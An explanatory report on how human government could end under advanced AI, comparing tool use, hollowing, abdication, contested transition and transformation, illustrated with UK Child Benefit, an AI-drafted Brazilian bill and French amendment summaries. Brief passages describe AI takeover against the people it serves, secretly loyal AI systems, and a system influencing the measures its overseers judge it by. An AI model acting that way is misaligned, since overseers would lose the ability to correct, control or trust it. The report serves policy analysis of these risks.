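# How Human Government Could End Under Advanced AI: Five Pathways Compared

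## What human control of government means, and five ways it could change

People have so far done the work of government. Legislators write rules, officials apply them, judges hear complaints, and voters in a democracy can remove those in charge. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do most of this work, people might no longer be the ones who govern. Researchers have described outcomes ranging from better public services under elected control to a permanent loss of human influence.

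Whether a family in the United Kingdom receives Child Benefit is an ordinary government decision. The benefit pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. Parliament sets the rule, which broadly requires a claimant to live in the country and be responsible for a child under 16, or for a young person of 16 to 19 in full-time non-advanced education or approved training. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, applies the rule to about 6.9 million families. A family that disagrees with a decision normally has one month to ask for it to be reconsidered, according to HMRC's *What to do if you think your Child Benefit or Guardian's Allowance decision is wrong* (2025), and can then go to an independent tribunal. The official guide *How to appeal against a decision made by HM Revenue and Customs* adds that an appeal is possible only where the law gives a right to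 one. Elected politicians can change the terms, sometimes without changing the eligibility rule. For example, the Chancellor's freeze on tax thresholds will help bring a forecast 35,000 more families by 2028-29 into a charge that recovers the benefit from higher earners, as City AM reported in *Fiscal drag to push thousands of families into child benefit tax charge*.

On paper, then, control runs from voters through Parliament to HMRC, with a tribunal to catch mistakes. It worked differently in 2025, when HMRC expanded its use of Home Office travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that these staff were not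 available in time for the full rollout, and that HMRC judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. In May 2025, a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The data matching also went back five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

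HMRC opened 23,794 child benefit enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended payments as it opened them. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that of the roughly 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026, about 14,400 claimants were eligible. In Northern Ireland, where people could fly out and come home over the land border, 744 out of 826 were eligible. MPs called the approach "cavalier", the BBC reported in *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. HMRC had already started to change it within two to four weeks of the first problems. It brought back a simpler payroll check and backdated payments to eligible claimants, and from March 2026 it gave people a month to prove eligibility before suspending payments.

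No AI made these decisions. Software matched records and people did the rest, so the right to decide and the power to decide can separate without advanced AI.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to decide, while effective control is the ability to change the outcome in practice. In May 2025 Parliament and ministers had formal control over Child Benefit, but the people at a working-level meeting had much of the effective control over who would go without it that autumn.

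*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of the gap between the right to decide and actual control over decisions. A superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, and each may or may not learn what the projects are worth. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed superior does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, because their interests overlap at least in part and a blind choice could be worse. If *p* is the chance that the superior is informed and *q* the chance that the subordinate is, the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − *p*) × *q*. For illustration, suppose a minister is informed about one decision in twenty and her department about nine in ten. The department then effectively makes about 86% of the decisions, although the minister retains the right to overrule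 any of them.

Overload and urgency lower *p*, the chance that the superior knows enough to decide for herself. Aghion and Tirole wrote about human organisations, but an AI system could take the subordinate's place. If it read every file, it would push *q*, the subordinate's chance of knowing enough, towards 1, while the volume of its output pushed *p* towards 0. This need not do harm if the system's aims match the minister's, so its aims matter as much as its competence. In the model, the superior can always reverse a decision once she knows enough, but a government could lose that ability, for instance if nobody in the department could any longer work out a family's entitlement without the system.

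An institution can lose control at one level and keep it at another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to set and reset goals, sense what is happening and respond, command enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and keep the organisation's parts working towards compatible ends. HMRC's rollout was weak on sensing. Its measures tracked compliance, and HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring a payment. Parliament, one level up, still had its auditors, its committee and its power to legislate.

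Advanced AI means AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work of governing, such as drafting laws, judging claims and planning budgets, at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals that the people responsible for it intend, so a well-aligned system can still serve people with bad goals. People disagree about how close the systems of late 2026 are to advanced AI. Chin and colleagues argued in July 2026 that AI far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some degree of control. They also describe how developers are planning for such a loss. Meta's 2026 safety policy, for example, lists autonomous AI research and a model's awareness of tests and monitoring among the capabilities that could enable it.

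### Four tests and five pathways

Writers on AI and government have proposed many scenarios, most of which fit into five categories. We can compare them by asking the same four questions about each. Who makes the final decision, in practice as well as on paper? Did people choose the arrangement? Can they reverse it? Whose interests does it serve?

Whether the change can be reversed is especially important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence on AI nor temporary delegation meets that standard.

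On the *tool pathway*, AI does work for government, but people set the goals. Parliament would still decide who should receive Child Benefit. An AI system might use the travel data and payroll records to propose a decision in each case, and a family could appeal a bad decision to a tribunal with the power to overturn it. People make the final decision, chose the arrangement through their representatives, and can end it. The arrangement serves citizens about as well as their politics does, which may be badly, since a government can use an obedient tool to cut payments to families that need them.

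*Hollowing* leaves elections, parliaments and courts in place, but their decisions no longer determine what happens. MPs might debate Child Benefit each year using options, costings and draft clauses that all came from AI systems, and a tribunal might be able to test one system's reasons only by asking another. People formally keep the final decision, but in practice it passes to the systems, to the firms that run them, or to nobody, because, as Chin and colleagues point out, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Nobody has to choose the overall result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how decisions that are each reasonable can together weaken the institutions through which people object and revise. People keep the right to reverse course but gradually lose the staff and knowledge needed to use it, and government may come to serve interests other than those of citizens.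 This is the political part of gradual disempowerment, the thesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step without any AI seizing power.

*Abdication*, or handover, is a knowing decision by people or their representatives to give final authority to AI. A legislature might, for example, make an AI system's ruling on every benefit claim final, with no appeal to a tribunal, because voters have come to trust the system more than they trust HMRC. A majority at the time makes this choice, and later generations have no say in it. Whether anyone can undo the handover depends on its terms and on whether people keep the means to enforce them. A parliament that can in practice take the power back the next year has only delegated it, and is still on the tool pathway. The arrangement serves the interests its founders specified, provided the system stays aligned.

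In a *contested transition*, conflict among human groups, states or AI systems decides who has control. One form is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small human group seizes power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes the greatest risk of secretly loyal AI systems to leaders inside AI projects, especially leaders who have replaced their employees with systems loyal to them alone. Another form is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the will of the people they were supposed to serve. The winner makes the final decision without the agreement of most people, who can reverse it only while the winner's control is incomplete, and probably only through another struggle. Such a ruler might keep paying Child Benefit every week, but only by choice, because no court could enforce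 the payments.

*Transformation* changes who or what counts as a member of the political community, so that people and AI systems govern together, or merged forms of the two govern. AI members might vote on the rate of Child Benefit, for example. The final decision belongs to a mixed body, which people may have created deliberately or drifted into. Reversal would mean expelling members who by then held rights, so it could be wrong as well as difficult. Government serves the enlarged community, in which humans might be a minority. An AI delegate, a system that argues, negotiates or votes on behalf of one citizen, does not by itself bring about transformation, because it remains a tool as long as the citizen can instruct and recall it.

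| Pathway | Who makes the final decision? | Did people choose the arrangement? | Can they reverse it? | Whose interests does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | People, through elected government | Yes | Yes | Citizens', as far as their politics represents them |
| Hollowing | People on paper; in practice AI systems, the firms that run them, or nobody | Only piece by piece | In law yes; in practice less and less | Unclear, and liable to drift from citizens' |
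| Abdication | AI | Yes, knowingly | Only if the terms allow it and people keep the means | Those specified at the handover, if alignment holds |
| Contested transition | The winner: a human group, a state or AI systems | Mostly no | Only while the winner's hold is incomplete | The winner's |
| Transformation | A mixed body of people and AI, or merged forms | Possibly | Doubtful, since new members would hold rights | The enlarged community's |

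### Human rule, democratic rule and movement between pathways

Only some of these pathways end human government. The tool pathway leaves it in place, abdication ends it in whatever areas people hand over, and a successful AI takeover ends it completely. Hollowing is less clear-cut, because the control that voters lose may pass to a company's directors, who are also human. Under transformation, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether human government has ended.

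An AI-assisted dictatorship belongs in its own category because a dictator with loyal AI destroys democratic control, but a human still rules. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes democracy as a system in which the people hold political power, rather than monarchs or oligarchs. Democratic control is the citizens' share of that power, meaning their ability to set what government does, and to reverse it, through elections, courts and public pressure. Better alignment would not solve this problem, because it would make the dictator's AI systems more dependable.

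Both worries are older than AI. In 1840, Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* described an "immense and tutelary power" that would look after its citizens, bind them with small, complicated rules, and "degrade men without tormenting them". Citizens would still elect their masters. Tocqueville thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit this condition, which later readers call soft despotism. It closely resembles hollowing, except that human administrators run it.

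*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all qualify, so a singleton would not necessarily end human rule. Bostrom worried that a bad singleton could be permanent. It would have no rival states to overtake it or set a better example, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer reverse.

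A country can move from one pathway to another. AI can begin as a tool and slide into hollowing as officials stop checking its work, and a parliament that no longer decides much may find it easy to vote away its remaining powers. Replacing civil servants with software also removes people who might have refused an unlawful order, which helps anyone planning a coup. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues for treating AI futures as branching pathways, in which public alarm feeds back into decisions, and doubts that gradual disempowerment would unfold smoothly. It says that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but that an AI takeover attempt could come whatever the public thought. The argument rests on social mechanisms and historical analogies, and it does not establish when a correction will come in time. HMRC's correction came after thousands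 of eligible families had lost payments, so it was only partly in time. It depended on claimants who could reach a person by telephone and staff who could restore the payroll check.

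## AI as a tool of elected government

On the tool pathway, people use AI to do some of the work of government and can refuse what it produces. Lawmaking is a good test of whether they can do so in practice, because several people normally handle a bill before it takes effect.

### Lawmaking with AI

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, wanted to spare residents the cost of replacing stolen water meters. He typed a 289-character instruction into ChatGPT, which returned a bill of eight articles with a written justification. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), the first version broke off early because of a length limit. Rosário did not notice until the council's drafting office warned him, and he went back to ChatGPT for the rest. ChatGPT also added a provision he had not asked for, exempting the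 owner from water bills until the new meter arrived, which he liked and kept.

All 36 councillors voted for the bill that October without knowing where it came from, the South China Morning Post reported. The mayor signed it, it took effect on 23 November, and Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role six days later. The drafting office, the councillors and the mayor could each have rejected the text, and the drafting office did catch a fault. But none of them knew about ChatGPT's role, and knowing might have changed the result. Rosário told the Associated Press, in remarks carried by Fox News, that if he had disclosed it earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, called it a "dangerous precedent", although no law prohibited using ChatGPT in this way. Little was at stake, since the law's eight articles about water meters are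 easy to understand and the council can amend or repeal them like any other local law. Sossmeier was thinking of more complex laws. A councillor who assumes that a colleague has thought through every clause may not read a long bill carefully enough.

France uses AI at a later stage, when members of parliament try to change a bill. The system's main users work for the government, although the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe it in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) as a model to help Parliament consider amendments. Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues explain in *LLaMandement* (2024) that the finance ministry and other departments developed the system for the officials who brief ministers. These officials collect the amendments once the deadline passes, look for similar earlier ones, send each to the ministry concerned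 and summarise it for the minister's notes.

The 2024 finance bill attracted about 5,400 amendments. Software assigned 94% of them in under ten minutes, leaving a little over 300 for people to assign. A text-matching program found existing counterparts for about one in six amendments. The finance ministry used simple keyword rules to assign amendments and a decades-old technique to match them, so neither job needed advanced AI. Only summarizing the amendments required a large language model, which the developers adapted from Meta's LLaMA.

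Officials can correct a summary, ministers can ignore it, and members of parliament vote on the amendment itself. An amendment from October 2023 would have raised a tax-free allowance for people who cycle or share cars to work from €800 to €1,000 a year, and paid for it with an extra duty on tobacco. If a summary left out the tobacco duty, a minister who read nothing else would be misinformed, but the amendment's sponsors could point out the omission in debate. The French government also published the model and its training data, so an opposition party could run the same system and compare results.

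Volume is the greater difficulty, because parties sometimes file thousands of amendments to slow a bill down while the time limits stay the same. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior ends up approving what a subordinate proposes, and this applies to a minister with 5,400 summaries to read. AI could add to the load as well as relieve it, because sponsors can use it to write more amendments.

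The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a far more ambitious plan. According to the Dubai Media Office, its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to lead work on a system that would speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* summarises a January 2026 white paper in which the government imagines a live digital replica of all the country's laws and court rulings. The system would find gaps and conflicts, draft new rules for people to review, and measure the effects of laws in force.

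As of November 2026, the government was still developing the system. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, hopes to open it to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Specialists would review its drafts. UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) makes human legislators responsible for approving and issuing regulations. Al Hammadi insists in UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human".

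The promised speed may be hard to reconcile with careful review. Suppose a law takes 20 weeks, with 12 for research and drafting and eight for review. A 70% cut would leave six weeks in total, so reviewers would have less time than before even if drafting were instant. The white paper ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", but the effect of that principle will depend mainly on how officials apply it.

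Voters could not reject the UAE project's output, because the country's rulers hold the final power over federal law. The Federal National Council, half of whose members are chosen in limited elections, only advises. The project could therefore keep lawmaking under human control without making it democratic. An elected government that copied the software would need to provide democratic control itself.

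### The Habermas Machine

AI might also help before anyone drafts a law, by finding out what citizens could agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate rules come from free discussion among equals.

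Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the software used these predictions to hold a simulated election. Members read the winning statement, wrote criticisms of it, and received a version revised in light of their criticisms.

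The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. When participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the machine's about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. Analysis of the texts suggested that the revised statements included dissenting opinions while still following the majority. The team found similar effects in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population.

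This is good evidence that AI can write statements that people with different opinions will endorse, but weaker evidence that it can replace a skilled mediator, because the human mediators were participants assigned to the job and a 56% preference is modest. The assembly repeated the result with a different sample, but the same team ran it. Participants also never spoke to each other, although Habermas thought an agreement got its legitimacy from the exchange itself. The team acknowledged that the machine does not check facts, so a group could converge on a false belief.

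Participants kept the final say because they could criticise a statement or refuse to endorse it, but they had less influence over which drafts reached them. The simulated election removed most drafts before anyone saw them, so whoever trained the two models could favour some kinds of compromise without the group noticing. A parliament using such a system could reduce this risk by publishing the discarded drafts and letting citizens propose their own. Such a system mediates for a whole group, unlike an AI delegate, which would argue for one citizen.

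### The case that this pathway is the default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to remain a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in charge. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Adoption depends on how fast organisations can change their jobs, rules and habits. Factories, for instance, took roughly 40 years to gain the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

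They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can affect only what people connect it to, and people can limit its access, monitor it, audit it and build in ways to stop it. They predict that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. If they are right, governments will have time to learn from small failures before risking large ones.

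A case from public administration offers some support for the claim about slow adoption. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings, a problem that better software would not have solved.

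Schneier and Sanders similarly conclude that people will not be "fully governed by AI anytime soon" but that governments already use it to govern. By the end of 2024, one in five state-level legislative staff in the United States reported using AI, and another two in five were considering it. Judges have begun to consult it on the ordinary meaning of words. Schneier and Sanders think AI amplifies whoever uses it. A legislator who controls a trustworthy system might depend less on lobbyists to draft bills, but legislative offices that use AI mainly to write down what party leaders want would give up their power to those leaders.

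AI capabilities have advanced quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long, mostly in software and related technical fields. This makes it harder to argue that AI will be unable to do much of a government's work. It does not refute the claim about adoption, and a system that fails about half of such tasks still needs someone to check its work.

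The UAE's wider plans are a more direct test. The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026) reports that the country introduced its first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in May 2026. They work in tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. The government wants agents to deliver half of its services within two years and plans to train 80,000 employees to use them. The tax department's experience suggests reasons why the government might miss that deadline. If it meets the deadline, adoption in government will have taken years rather than the decades suggested by Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison.

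Their argument is weaker still where the people who adopt AI do not suffer from its mistakes. A firm that sells faulty machinery loses customers, but the families who lost Child Benefit payments in 2025 could not switch to another tax authority. Schneier and Sanders give the American example of a programme at the agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance scheme mainly for older people. The programme rewards companies for using AI to reject requests for treatment considered wasteful. Critics call this a bounty on denying care. People set that goal and can withdraw it, so the AI is still a tool, but neither the agency nor its contractors suffer when a patient goes without treatment.

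It is therefore reasonable to treat the tool pathway as the starting point, but whether it will last is less certain. Schneier and Sanders say that AI has entered government largely without people's notice or consent, and a society that did not decide to adopt it may not notice when supervision of it stops working.

### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues doubt that liberal government will survive by default. They draw on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society. If the state is much stronger than society, it becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that people cannot restrain. If it is much weaker, it becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot enforce laws or protect anyone. Free societies occupy the corridor between the two and are not guaranteed to stay there.

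Bullock and colleagues examine artificial general intelligence that is at least as capable as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. This is close to what this report means by advanced AI. They describe its effects at three levels. AI could replace the judgement of individual officials, such as a caseworker's decision that a family deserves more time. It could turn departments from hierarchies of people into connected software systems. It could also change how citizens tell their government what they want.

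Child Benefit shows how each of these could push a country either way. A tax authority with advanced AI could push it toward despotism by examining every claimant family's travel, pay and bank records every day. In any dispute, the authority would know far more than the family, and no caseworker would be in a position to object. But claimants could use AI too. If every family could send a well-argued appeal against every decision at almost no cost, tribunals built for a small number of cases might stop functioning, and the government could lose the ability to apply its own rules.

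A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. Giving citizens powerful AI helps them resist an overbearing state, but it also helps criminals and private organisations ignore a weak one. Bullock and colleagues propose technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and rules that can adapt. They also recommend privacy-enhancing technology, which could let a government check whether someone qualifies for a payment without seeing the rest of their records. These measures would strengthen the state and its citizens together, as staying in the corridor requires. Nobody has measured the corridor's width, so the metaphor is more useful for spotting risks in both directions than for predicting how much AI a government can safely use.

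### When checks on power fail together

Staying in the corridor depends on checks such as courts, auditors and elections. Democracies have several checks partly because any one may fail. For example, a central bank can be secretive about its reasoning, but the legislature can still question the bank's governor and see whether inflation has met the target, and politicians can appoint a new governor.

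Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this independence assumes that the people who govern and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds, which political theorists have never had to state. He imagines a superintelligent system with authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. Its constitution lets people suspend or dissolve it and requires them to reauthorise it regularly. It is also at least minimally aligned, meaning it tries to carry out its mandate.

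Even so, Rost finds that three safeguards would weaken together. *Legitimacy*, in one influential account, requires reasons that citizens can follow. *Accountability* requires an overseer who can judge whether the system's explanation is a good one. *Non-domination* means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives, even power they never use, so citizens must be able to contest decisions effectively. All three depend on people being able to evaluate the system for themselves, so people lose all three if its reasoning is beyond them. Judging the system by its results only partly solves this problem, because it might also understand the measures of success better than its overseers do and be able to influence those measures.

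Rost distinguishes two ways people can fail to follow an AI's reasoning: *opacity*, where they lack the tools to inspect it, and *incomprehensibility*, where they could see every step and still not understand. Better research tools could reduce opacity. Rost thinks incomprehensibility would require new political theory, because existing accounts of legitimacy do not cover what a justification means when its audience cannot understand it.

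Rost calls an asymmetry "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work. His claim that safeguards fail under radical asymmetry is therefore true almost by definition, and the definition leaves open how capable a system must be to reach that point. He also assumes a single system and accepts that several, with different objectives, might check each other. The more useful part of his argument for present governments is that checks that appear separate can depend on one shared ability. Ordinary institutions can create the same dependence by relying on one supplier.

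Oversight bodies that rely on the same AI system can be much more likely to miss the same abuses. Suppose an auditor, a tribunal and a parliamentary committee each miss one abuse of power in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same abuse one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose all three use the same AI system to read the evidence, and each still misses one abuse in ten. If they miss exactly what the system misses, all three fail together one time in ten, a hundred times as often.

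Most real cases would fall in between. Let *c* be the share of abuses that the shared system hides from all three bodies, and let *u* be the chance that each body independently misses any other abuse. Each body's miss rate is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*u*, which we keep at 0.1. The chance that all three miss a given abuse is *c* + (1 − *c*)*u*³.

| Share of abuses that the shared system hides | Chance that all three checks miss an abuse |
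|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 93 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |

If the system hides even one abuse in a hundred from all three bodies, joint failures become almost eleven times as common. A fourth body that uses the same system would miss those abuses too. An independent check can help more, even if it is less accurate. When all three bodies share every mistake, a journalist who misses three abuses in ten but works from different evidence would cut the joint failure rate from 10% to 3%.

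### Staff, separate systems and binding law

A government that wants AI to remain a tool therefore needs officials who can judge its output without asking the same system. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment with over 750 management consultants, who completed 12.2% more tasks with AI and did them better, but performed worse when a task was beyond the AI's abilities. Officials have to know which tasks those are, and the answer changes with each new model. Training people to use AI, as the UAE plans to do, does not by itself teach them when to reject its output, and human reviewers often approve automated decisions they should have stopped. HMRC's trouble with the payroll check suggests that governments should keep enough experienced staff to do part of the work by hand.

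Parliaments, courts and auditors also need AI of their own. A committee that can question a minister's figures only through the ministry's system is relying on the body it is supposed to oversee. Schneier and Sanders accept that a judge may choose an AI model to assist her, but worry about one company's product dominating the courts. Separate contracts only partly help, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. Open models like the French one make outside checks cheaper, but an opposition that runs the government's own model will miss the same problems unless it also reads the amendments or uses another tool.

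Staff and separate systems will not be enough if developers can refuse to explain how their products work. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case that Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer claimed the method as a trade secret, and the court could not compel disclosure. The court ruled that judges could use the score to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and required warnings about the program's limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that experts could have understood, so the only obstacle was legal.

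The European Union (EU) has gone furthest in closing this gap. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These powers let the Commission get information without relying on developers' goodwill, but it needs staff who can interpret that information.

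Illinois has chosen to legislate for audits of AI developers. An audit adds an independent check if the auditor has its own experts and test methods. An auditor that relies mainly on tests the developer designed, or uses the developer's model to interpret the results, may repeat the developer's mistakes.

The American federal government has settled for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could be valuable, but no court can enforce the accord. A company that found its commitments too expensive could legally abandon them, perhaps just when a government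 had come to depend on its systems.

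## How citizens could lose influence while elections continue

Governments have had reason to serve their citizens because they needed people's taxes, work and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need. Elections would continue, but governments would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

### What governments need from citizens

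Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike and boycott companies. They also do it without intending to, because an economy, army or civil service that runs on people has to keep them alive, reasonably skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a country without it.

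The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people as they came to rely on them for money and soldiers. A government that wants a competitive economy needs educated workers, and one that wants a motivated army has to offer its soldiers something worth defending. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff the police.

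AI could weaken a government's dependence on its citizens in three areas: tax, the security forces and law. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the profits they generate, and a government will gain little by educating its people or helping them to be productive. A government that mistreats the population it recruits soldiers and police from now risks a mutiny, but autonomous weapons would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance might detect a protest movement before it grew. Officials and judges now apply the law with some discretion. If AI systems wrote and interpreted most of it, the law might become too complex for citizens to use without an AI system of their own.

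The families who wrongly lost Child Benefit in 2025 could put pressure on the government by voting, complaining to their MPs and appealing. They also had leverage because the government needed their work and taxes, and some of them probably worked for it. If AI did all that work, they would keep their votes and their right to appeal, but the government would no longer need their work or taxes.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, life might seem to improve, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Politicians would still pass laws, but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In the more extreme outcome, people would struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

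### How losses in one area spread to others

In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. People therefore influence what the economy produces both as workers and as customers. A worker replaced by AI loses both kinds of influence unless she has another source of income.

Culture has also depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, which until now they could do only through human beings. An ideology that destroyed the communities that adopted it therefore tended to disappear. AI systems can write, select and pass on material themselves, so a harmful idea might no longer need a healthy human community to survive.

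Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which these institutions can correct each other, as when governments regulate markets, can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly use their profits to win political favours that make them even richer.

Attempts to fix one loss of influence can also cause another. If a government replaces lost wages with payments to every household, people will have money to spend, but they will depend on the government when it no longer depends on their taxes, which will give it economic leverage over them. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content likewise gains power over what they read and watch.

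Competition drives these changes. Firms adopt AI because their competitors do, and governments adopt it to keep up with rival states, even if all of them would prefer that nobody had adopted it.

### When rulers give way

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) explains the spread of voting rights in the nineteenth century as a strategic decision by elites who wanted to prevent unrest and revolution. Payments alone would not have reassured the public, because the elite could stop them once the danger had passed. Voting rights made the promise of redistribution credible by changing who would make future decisions. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

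A simplified version of this reasoning fits in one line. Rulers concede when

*C* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the concession, *p* is the chance that resistance succeeds if they refuse, and *L* is what they would lose if it did. Suppose the rulers of an imaginary country hold wealth and privileges worth 1,000, and citizens demand a school system that would cost the rulers 100. All the numbers in the table are invented.

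| Situation | Cost of conceding (*C*) | Chance that resistance succeeds (*p*) | Rulers' loss if it does (*L*) | *p* × *L* | Rulers' best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and staff the army | 100 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | Concede |
| AI replaces workers and soldiers | 100 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Refuse |
| AI also triples the rulers' wealth | 100 | 2% | 3,000 | 60 | Refuse |
| AI also makes schools cheaper | 40 | 2% | 3,000 | 60 | Concede |

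While rulers depend on human workers and soldiers, refusing citizens' demands can be too risky, because a general strike could stop the factories and soldiers might side with the strikers. Once AI runs the factories and the army, a strike stops very little and there are few soldiers left to mutiny. This does not always leave people worse off. If AI makes a good school system cheap enough, rulers may provide one to avoid even a small risk of unrest. But citizens would have the schools only as long as rulers judged them worth providing.

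Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects AI to reduce the threat that citizens pose to elites, because elites would need fewer workers and citizens would be less able or willing to protest. He cites research by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases helped suppress unrest. Carvalho concludes that elites might abandon public education and pensions and see no reason to fund a basic income. He considers this catastrophe unlikely but worth attention.

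The formula fits a dictatorship better than a democracy, because voters can remove an elected government without a strike or a mutiny, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. The thesis therefore also requires that votes lose their force once citizens have nothing else to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that depends less on its citizens loses less by reducing their rights. The main dispute is whether elections can protect people without that dependence, and some countries have already partly tested this.

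### The evidence from oil states

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its money from sources such as oil instead of from taxing its people. If governments serve citizens because they need them, rentier states should be less democratic.

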